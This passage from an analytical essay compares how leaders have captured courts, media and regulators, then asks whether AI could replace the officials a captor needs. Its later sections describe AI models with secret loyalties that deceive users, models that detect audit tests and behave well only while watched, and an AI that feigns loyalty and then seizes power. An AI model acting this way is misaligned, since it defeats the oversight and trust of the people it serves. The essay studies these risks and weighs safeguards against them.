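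Political scientists call Orbán's method executive aggrandisement. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines it as a process in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through changes that are put to a vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official. The leaders can claim that voters wanted each change. In Turkey, for example, a 2014 law gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months, more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Fujimori had used troops to get a comparable hold on Peru's courts.

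Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s, including Fujimori's, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Military coups against democracies also became much rarer after the Cold War, which she attributes partly to the aid sanctions that now follow them. If foreign pressure explains much of the change, leaders may have chosen legal methods to avoid punishment by other governments, and they could return to force if that punishment stopped. Some leaders still attempt self-coups. Tunisia's president carried one out in 2021, and South Korea's president tried and failed to impose martial law in 2024.

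Bermeo also observes that executive aggrandisement happens where a majority already supports the leader or is starting to. A popular leader can win the votes he needs in parliament or a referendum. We can therefore learn little from Orbán and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about how much force an unpopular captor would need.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik, 2014) examined whether democracies become safer with age. It distinguished military coups from takeovers by incumbents, and looked for a point after which the risk of each fell sharply and stayed low. New democracies reached such a point for coups but not for takeovers by incumbents. A democracy old enough to have a low risk of a coup may therefore be no safer from a takeover by its own president.

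However, Svolik classified breakdowns by who caused them. An incumbent can use troops, as Fujimori did, so the result does not show that takeovers are peaceful. A method that looks for a sharp drop in risk could also miss a gradual one.

### How common and how fast

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the latest worldwide figures in *Democracy Report 2026*. Their institute, V-Dem, asks thousands of scholars and country experts to rate political institutions. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the government.

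In 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic. Governments in 32 of them had increased media censorship, making it the most common tactic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those were no longer democracies by 2025. Nord and colleagues conclude that once a democracy starts to decline, it is more likely to break down than to survive.

That conclusion leaves out nine current or former democracies that the report lists as having declined and then begun to recover. In four of them, democracy broke down before the recovery began. Including all nine gives 19 breakdowns in 37 countries, or 51 percent. The share could still rise, because eight of the surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years.

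These totals also mix peaceful and violent methods. The 44 countries include Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers seized power in 2022 and 2023 respectively. The totals are better evidence that leaders attack the media almost everywhere than that leaders can capture them without an army.

Legal methods can work quickly. Nord and colleagues write that El Salvador's democracy score fell between 2019 and 2021 at a rate otherwise seen almost only after military coups. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, while Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to fall by as much. The largest American declines were in Congress's oversight of the president, the rule of law, civil liberties and freedom of expression.

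The American figure rests on experts' judgement of events that were still unfolding, and some experts may have reacted to the president's rhetoric as well as his actions. The figure could also be too high because it doesn't yet reflect any elections held after 2024. V-Dem explains that it rates elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 score still uses its assessment of the 2024 elections. The next report will be the first to include the 2026 midterms.

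### Winning further elections

Fujimori, Putin and Orbán all won elections after gaining control of overseers. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) gives a general account of how such rulers survive. Many twentieth-century dictators killed or imprisoned thousands of people to frighten the rest. More recent ones try to convince the public that they govern well, using propaganda and buying off or censoring the educated minority who know better. The paper's data show that recent autocracies use less violence, try harder to hide it, and imitate democratic institutions more.

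*A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) models force as one item in a ruler's budget. Citizens cannot directly observe whether the ruler is competent, so they judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and what informed people tell them through independent media. They overthrow him if they decide he is incompetent. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, rewards for informed people who keep quiet, or police to put down an uprising, and he will have fewer uprisings to put down if he keeps his critics quiet.

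The model fits Hungary quite well, since Orbán's captured outlets could not hide a stagnant economy. He also faced an election, so voters who had lost confidence in him could remove him without an uprising.

Captured overseers give a leader only limited help. In Italy and Russia, television moved the national vote by between one and nine points, which cannot save a leader who is twenty points behind. Such leaders therefore often change how the election is run, long before polling day. One observer whom Bermeo quotes remarked that "today, only amateurs steal elections on election-day." These leaders keep rivals off the ballot, fill electoral commissions with supporters and rewrite the rules.

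A ruler who rarely uses force may still depend on it. Baruch Ivcher lost his Peruvian television channel through official papers, but police accompanied the judge who came to enforce them. A broadcaster pays even an ordinary fine because it expects someone to enforce it. Orbán inherited police and courts that already carried out official orders, so nobody had to recruit them. His case therefore makes capture look easier than it would be for someone starting outside the state.

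### Staying in office after losing

Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026, and Péter Magyar's cabinet took office about a month later. The officials Orbán's party had put in place then lost their posts too. According to Antena 3's *Construit să dureze la nesfârșit, desființat în câteva luni*, President Tamás Sulyok signed the constitutional amendment that ended his own term, and he left in mid-July. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt, a long-standing ally of Orbán. The new government did not need soldiers to remove Sulyok, though a former adviser to Orbán called the removal unacceptable and said it had no legal basis.

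A leader who has lost an election can no longer rely on people obeying the government out of habit. The leader can use captured television to accuse the other side of cheating, but needs police or soldiers to keep the winner out of the ministries, clear the crowds and arrest people who insist on counting the votes. If the police and army refuse, the leader has to leave. They can also stand aside and let courts, crowds and officials settle the dispute, which usually helps whoever has the better claim to have won.

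Recent attempts have gone in different directions:

- In Bolivia, the military forced Evo Morales to resign after the disputed 2019 election, which the authorities then annulled.
- In Guatemala, the ruling elites tried many times to overturn the 2023 result, but Bernardo Arévalo took office in January 2024.
- In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup.
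- In the United States, Donald Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, failed, and left office in January 2021.

Bermeo argues that power "can be clawed back" as long as some electoral competition survives. Writing at the end of 2015, she pointed to Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. But courts loyal to President Nicolás Maduro blocked the new legislature, a rival assembly took over its powers in 2017, and the army stayed on his side. The opposition controlled no armed force that could make the government respect the election result.

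Loyal commanders may not be enough either. An officer who accepts a promotion from a leader may still refuse to fire on crowds for him. The officers Montesinos had promoted did not keep Fujimori in office in 2000. Perhaps they would have refused, or perhaps he never asked them.

A captor who controls the electoral commission and the highest court can have them declare him the winner of an election even if he lost. An officer who would refuse to join a coup may then obey him because his orders look lawful. Nord and colleagues find that electoral authorities have become less independent in 25 of the 44 countries where democracy is declining. In Georgia, the governing party stayed in office after a 2024 election that several observers called rigged. Even with captured overseers, a captor still needs soldiers to obey him if enough people reject the result. All this assumes that soldiers and officials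 are human and can refuse orders.

### Captors who held no public office

Nearly all the people who captured much of a state already held public office or worked for someone who did. Montesinos was never elected, but he ran a state intelligence agency. Berlusconi began as the private owner of a television network, but the network survived because a prime minister overruled the judges. He gained influence over public television only after becoming prime minister himself.

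Private owners who opposed a government usually lost, as Ivcher, Vladimir Gusinsky and Lajos Simicska did. An owner can embarrass a government, but only the government can cancel licences or bring fraud charges.

Firms have captured overseers without force, but on a smaller scale. Enron and Boeing could not have used their influence over an auditor or an agency to dismiss a judge or silence a broadcaster. They also had little reason to try, because they wanted to protect their profits, which did not require governing a country.

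Georgia is the hardest case for this pattern. Bidzina Ivanishvili, a billionaire, founded the governing party, Georgian Dream, and was prime minister only from 2012 to 2013. Nord and colleagues cite a report by Transparency International's Georgian branch that still calls him the country's real ruler. If that is right, a private person can direct a state for years without holding office, though Ivanishvili does so through a party that won elections and ministers who command the police.

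The pattern is also partly a matter of definition, since a person who controls a whole state will usually hold one of its offices or choose those who do. Private wealth helped Berlusconi and Ivanishvili reach that position, though both also had to win over voters.

### Cases that left good records

The table can't show how much force capture usually takes, because it covers only five countries, which were included because researchers know a lot about them. Montesinos kept receipts, Italy's regulator timed politicians' speeches, and a commercial company recorded who advertised in Hungarian newspapers. A captor who kept no records and never lost power would be much harder to study.

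This probably distorts the comparison in two ways. Evidence often comes out after a captor falls, as it did in Peru, so the best-documented captors may have lost more often than others. Attempts that failed early attract less research, which can make gaining control look easier than it is. A president who tried to take over a television regulator, met resistance and gave up might not appear in any study of media capture.

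*Democracy in trouble* pairs countries where an incumbent dismantled democracy with similar ones where the attempt failed. Leaders in both groups often attacked the media, the courts and civil society, using much the same tactics. Those who failed had made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders, and lost their positions as a result. Those who succeeded mostly avoided such mistakes or limited the damage, often by appealing to ethnic and populist loyalties.

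This would mean that it is hard to predict from a captor's early methods whether he will last. But a mistake is easier to recognise after someone has lost office because of it. If Orbán had won in 2026, the economic policies that now look like a blunder might have seemed a risk worth taking.

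## Whether AI could replace the people a captor needs

Vladimiro Montesinos's fall began when his bookkeeper took a videotape from his office. He would have been safer if software had kept his accounts, but captors have always had to rely on people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI might change this. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

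The argument assumes AI that is far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders think five to ten years is plausible. AI already persuades people better than elite debaters do in short written conversations. There is far less evidence that AI could run a ministry, which is a much longer and messier task.

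### Loyal staff, secret loyalties and private advice

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever leads an institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders the executive branch to adopt AI systems that put the president's instructions first and do little to check that they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the systems replace the officials anyway.

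An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. In 2025 Forethought judged that developers could already train models to deceive people, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. It expects detection to become harder if auditors have weaker AI than the developer, or if AI does so much of the development that few people see how a new model is made.

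A third possibility is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. A leader with far better advice than anyone else could find legal loopholes, choose allies and plan campaigns that opponents couldn't match. This could help a captor even before governments rely on AI for daily work, whereas loyal systems matter only once institutions use them.

### The path without an army

Much of the Forethought study is about military AI, but it also describes how an elected leader could use AI to remove checks on their power one at a time. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) calls this autocratisation and distinguishes it from coups that use an existing army or a privately built one.

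Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate far more people and focus on opponents. Loyal AI systems could replace officials in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. Taxes on AI companies might also raise so much that the government no longer needed prosperous citizens to fund it, as in some oil-rich countries.

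In Forethought's most detailed example, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages, and he has opponents watched and selectively sued. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature "without meaningful opposition".

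The last step is the least convincing. Alberto Fujimori used tanks to close Peru's Congress, and somebody would have to keep legislators out of the building in this scenario too. Police might do it if most of the public supported the leader and the order looked lawful. AI could help create both conditions, but the leader would still need police officers to obey.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that much of this could be done with today's tools or those of the next few years. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department, thinks presidents have struggled to control the federal government mainly because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. AI could read their messages, check their memos against the president's known views and flag disagreement. Rozenshtein and Forethought are partly describing different tasks. Existing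 AI can sort and monitor documents on a large scale, but a government that wanted to do without most of its officials would need something much more reliable.

### Which jobs AI could do

The table lists people that past captors relied on. Laws differ between countries, and the AI column is a rough judgement of how suitable each task is for AI.

| Person | Example of a captor's need | Could AI do the work? | Does the law usually require a person? | Does the work need physical force? |
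|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | Soldiers monitored Peru's media after the 1992 coup | Most of it | No | No |
| Editor | Editors at captured Hungarian outlets avoided corruption stories | Much of the selection and writing, but little of the work with sources | Usually not | No |
| Tax inspector | A threatened inspection can keep an owner quiet | Most of the record checking | Often, for the final decision | Only to seize property |
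| Prosecutor | A criminal charge helped to push Vladimir Gusinsky into selling NTV | Much of the research and drafting | Yes | For arrests |
| Auditor | Hungary's State Audit Office fined an opposition party | Much of the document checking | Usually, to sign the findings | No |
| Judge | Percy Escobar suspended Baruch Ivcher's rights in his television channel | Research and drafts | Yes | To enforce the ruling |
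| Police officer | Armed police raided Gusinsky's company | Surveillance and paperwork | Yes | Yes |

A law that requires a human prosecutor protects the public less if one prosecutor can sign hundreds of cases that AI has prepared. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government wants to charge 200 opponents within a year and each case takes a prosecutor three months. It needs 50 willing prosecutors. If each has a 2 percent chance of telling a journalist about the plan, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, the government needs only five prosecutors, and the chance of a leak falls to about 10 percent.

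Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, an American military system that analyses video, can now do work that used to take 2,000. Twenty people can still refuse orders or talk to outsiders, but a leader can choose 20 people for their loyalty much more easily than 2,000.

Police work will probably be the hardest to automate, because it needs robots as well as software. Forethought says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Until then, the main risk from AI is that a captor needs fewer people and can choose them more carefully.

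### A head of government

A head of government starts with the most useful powers for capture. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss members of most regulatory commissions at will. The president can therefore put loyal people in charge without AI, but controlling the staff below them is harder.

A captor could first use AI to identify who might resist. In January 2025 the Trump administration asked federal employees to accept new conditions or take a deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to classify the replies. It later used AI to judge, from employees' descriptions of their weekly work, whether that work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same tools could search every work email for signs of dissent, though he does not say that the department did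 this. Meta could not have refused to let the department use Llama, because anyone can download and run it.

The government could then use AI to choose whom to investigate. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines security-camera footage, mortgage applications, intelligence and data bought from companies. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system might find thousands of genuine offences, but a government could use it against its opponents and leave its allies alone. Defendants find it hard to prove that they were singled out unfairly, particularly if they did break the law.

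AI could also let a leader influence decisions they would never have had time to consider. Rozenshtein describes a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts that reviews whether each document fits the president's priorities, down to rules on wetlands permits and organic food labels. An official who disagreed with the model would have to overrule it on the record. Supporters could reasonably call this democratic, since voters elected the president and not the official, but the danger is greatest where the official's job is to act as a check on the president.

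Even with all this, the head of government would need engineers to install and maintain the systems, legislators to fund them, and judges to approve warrants and hear the cases. In the United States, state and local officials run elections, and the president cannot dismiss them. A leader who lost an election would still need police or soldiers to keep the winner out of office.

### The head of an AI developer

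The chief executive of a frontier developer has the best access to AI but cannot dismiss a regulator or bring charges. She could begin by keeping an advanced model for her own use and asking it how to lobby, whom to fund and which laws to exploit. Employees might not know how capable the model was if few of them could use it.

She could then sell AI to the government. Officials who rely on it for advice might see the world partly as the developer wants them to. A model with a secret loyalty could slant advice to thousands of officials at once, far more than a human adviser with divided loyalties could mislead.

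While people still build the models, this plan needs employees' cooperation, because several of them would probably notice an attempt to insert a secret loyalty. Forethought is most worried about the period after AI takes over that research, when a chief executive might no longer need their help. She would still need electricity, chips and data centres, which a government can take control of through a court order or the police. A government can also detain the executive herself, and three days in custody were enough to make Gusinsky agree to sell NTV.

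Her best chance is therefore probably an alliance with a head of government, who has the legal powers she lacks and needs her technology. But either could betray the other. Viktor Orbán's most important media ally turned against him in 2015, and a developer who helped a president capture regulators would know enough to do the president a lot of damage.

### A rich individual without office

A billionaire who owns no AI company can buy only the AI that everyone else can buy, but that AI would still reduce the number of people he needs. He could run hundreds of AI-written news sites like Acutus without hiring reporters who might object to his instructions.

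Cheap articles do not guarantee an audience, however, and Acutus had very few readers. The owner could buy outlets that already have an audience, as Skydance did with CBS. But his opponents could use AI to investigate him, and his main advantage over them would still be money.

The captor would also need someone in office, because a private person can't cancel a broadcasting licence, however much AI he has. He could found a party, as Silvio Berlusconi and Bidzina Ivanishvili did, and use AI to write its policies, choose its candidates and plan its campaign. But the candidates would still be people, and they might stop taking his advice once they controlled the police and the tax office.

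Someone who owns both an AI developer and a social network, as Elon Musk does, would have more means than an owner of only one. Such an owner would know what users were discussing and could change what they saw, but would still have no authority to order an arrest.

### What AI would do to the price of silence

Besley and Prat's model suggests which costs of capture AI would lower. In the earlier example, ten separate media owners each want a payment of 10 to stay silent. The government spends 2 for every 1 they receive, so silencing all ten costs it 200, twice what holding office is worth to it.

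AI could save the government the most by strengthening its threats. Threatening each owner with a loss of 6 cuts the total to 80, but only if the owners believe the threat. Tax inspectors have limited time, so owners may doubt that they would be inspected. If AI could examine every owner's accounts and raise the expected loss to 10, owners would gain nothing by publishing, and the government could silence them without paying. AI could also monitor whether each outlet kept its promise. Montesinos did this for large television channels, but monitoring hundreds of small ones would have taken him too much time.

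A developer could also save money by paying outlets with AI services. If a service worth 10 to a newspaper cost the developer only 2 to provide, the developer could silence ten owners for 20. Competition would weaken this method, because a newspaper that could buy a similar service from a rival developer for 3 would gain only 3 from getting it free.

The reward for publishing might fall too. If readers get the news from chatbots and never visit the newspaper that uncovered it, a scoop might be worth 4 to the paper's owner instead of 10. Silencing ten owners would then cost the government 80, less than the value of staying in office.

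AI could instead make silencing newspapers more expensive by helping more of them investigate. If AI tools for searching leaked accounts raise the number of newspapers able to uncover the scandal from four to six, the cost of silencing them rises from 80 to 120, and the government can no longer afford it.

A government might also bury a story under other messages instead of paying anyone to keep quiet. Rozenshtein expects AI to let governments produce personalised messages at almost no cost, and he argues that American free-speech law places no limit on how much a government says. Besley and Prat assume that one report informs every voter. If millions of automated messages kept most voters from seeing or believing the report, the government would have much less reason to buy silence.

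### When overseers rent AI from the firms they oversee

As of 13 April 2026, the American government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, about half of them in operation or being tested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The FBI, for example, uses algorithms to assess thousands of calls a day to its tip line, according to Rozenshtein.

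A conflict of interest arises when an overseer uses a company's AI to investigate that company. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission receives a million documents from OpenAI and sorts them with one of OpenAI's models. The company could learn what investigators were looking for from their prompts, or the model could fail to flag damaging documents. Researchers already face a milder version of this problem. Timoneda's study of political slant in chatbots used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge those companies' chatbots.

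Investigators could protect themselves by running the model on their own computers and checking a sample of its work with a rival developer's model. They could also plant documents they know to be damaging. If they planted ten, a model that missed half of such documents would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding them all. This test works well against carelessness or a crude bias, but a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

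An agency that relies on one AI supplier may also find it hard to switch. The Defense Department began removing Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems early in 2026 and was still doing so in September. A small regulator that had replaced its document reviewers with AI would be in a weaker position, because it would have no staff or other system ready to do the work.

### Reasons to doubt that it would work

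Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked whether existing checks would prevent extreme concentration of power, and whether the theory needs extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The doubt about speed applies more to exclusive access than to loyal staff, because a leader can have a far better adviser than everyone else only if one developer is well ahead. That is not the case while several companies release similar models. Forethought expects fewer competitors because training costs are rising, governments may centralise development, and AI that improves itself could widen the leading company's lead.

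Competition among AI developers gives less protection against a president who wants to staff the government with obedient AI. If one developer refuses to build such a system, the president can look for another that will, or adapt a model that anyone can download.

Governments are also slow to adopt software. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, write that advanced AI has yet to transform how the American executive branch works and that the branch will probably continue to lag behind the private sector in using it. The 3,611 uses in the inventory are consistent with this, because a tool that summarises meetings counts as one use, just as a tool that replaces a department would. Slow adoption gives legislators time to write rules. But a crisis could speed it up, and a leader who wanted obedient staff might introduce AI first in the few offices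 that mattered most.

Courts could stop some abuses, but AI might act before a judge could respond. If a system cancelled 10,000 people's benefits overnight, they could seek a remedy only after losing them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving courts better AI tools and studying whether government systems could obey court orders automatically. Judges' independence would still matter more than their tools, because a court that a president had packed could use AI to write better justifications for siding with him.

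Journalists, auditors and opposition parties can use AI as well, and it may help them more than it helps a government that already has thousands of staff. A single reporter using AI could check a ministry's contracts for signs of favouritism. But she would still need a court order, a freedom-of-information law or an insider to obtain unpublished documents.

If AI did the work, fewer insiders would remain to report abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues note that employees helped to expose the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and that government AI will protect secrets by default. They ask whether developers could design systems to report abuses to Congress. Forethought proposes AI that alerts independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Such a system would need to be reliable, because people would learn to ignore it if it often raised false alarms. A leader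 would also have a strong reason to turn it off.

AI could create new evidence, however. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, argues that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape government records as well as decisions. If a system logs each instruction, it creates a record that a president's spoken orders would not, and an engineer could leak that log or the next government could read it.

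The captor would also have to trust the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A ruler can jail a disobedient official but cannot punish a model, and people who lose their jobs to AI may turn against him. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a leading developer cannot always control its systems. This gives a cautious leader good reason not to rely on AI, though a reckless one might try anyway. Forethought adds that a model could appear loyal, help its owner take power and then seize it for itself.

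Finally, AI might not win elections for an unpopular government, just as captured media did not keep Orbán in power in 2026. Forethought imagines AI that produces landslide victories but concedes it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at political strategy. AI could also make a government more popular if it raised incomes, or less popular if it put many people out of work.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

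Forethought wants governments to adopt rules before AI can do much to help a captor. It says government AI should follow the law, serve an institution's official purpose and never advance a party's interests. It also says the AI models most capable at strategy should be available to the public, or at least to officials from several parties and to independent auditors.

A rule that AI must follow the law would not have stopped Orbán, because he changed the law first. The ban on partisan use is therefore more important, although it is harder to define. Testers could check part of it by giving a system pairs of tax files that differ only in whether the taxpayer supports or opposes the government. If the system recommends more inspections for opponents, it violates the ban. This test would not catch a government that used the system only in districts that voted against it.

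O'Keefe also points out that every law has gaps, and that a clever law-following AI would be good at finding them. He proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the functions that governments could most easily abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. To get an exception, the president would have to describe the proposed system in detail, including its tests and limits, and Congress would vote on it. Officials and suppliers who knowingly broke the ban could face prosecution.

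The default matters because Congress often fails to agree, and under O'Keefe's plan deadlock would leave the ban in place. Congress would first have to pass the ban, though, and Rozenshtein notes that a president can veto limits on presidential power. A president whose party controlled Congress might also get every exception they asked for. O'Keefe accepts that Congress lacks expertise and wants it to have its own AI office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority.

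Buying AI from several suppliers would reduce the damage from any one secret loyalty, because rival systems could check one another's work. The systems must be independent, since three contractors that all build on one developer's model could share the same hidden flaw. Audits could look for secret loyalties directly. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records behind it, but even METR's team at Anthropic does not normally see model designs. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that others could later check whether anyone had altered the model.

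A captor could remove these safeguards, just as Orbán changed Hungary's media laws. Forethought accepts this but still expects the safeguards to help, because some leaders will seize power only if an easy opportunity appears, and other powerful people would resist losing protections that benefit them. Berlusconi's account of his career offers some support for the first reason, since he said he had not planned to enter politics until his company's political protectors collapsed.

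Forethought also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this protection. Anthropic refused to drop restrictions because it was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and in February 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label two to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop using Claude and forbid its contractors to use it in their work for the department.

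The court's majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it accepted the department's fear that the company might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. That fear is reasonable, because a supplier that can stop a government from abusing a system may also be able to stop it from using the system lawfully. ETV Bharat reports that a federal judge in California had separately found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the Washington ruling did not bar the company from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

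Using several suppliers can therefore protect against a secret loyalty, but it can also make it easier for a government to escape a supplier's restrictions. To address both problems, the law would have to impose the same limits on every supplier, so that a president gained nothing by switching. Someone outside the president's control would also have to enforce those limits. Otherwise a captor could keep the audits, appoint loyal auditors and use their reports to exclude any developer that refused to cooperate.
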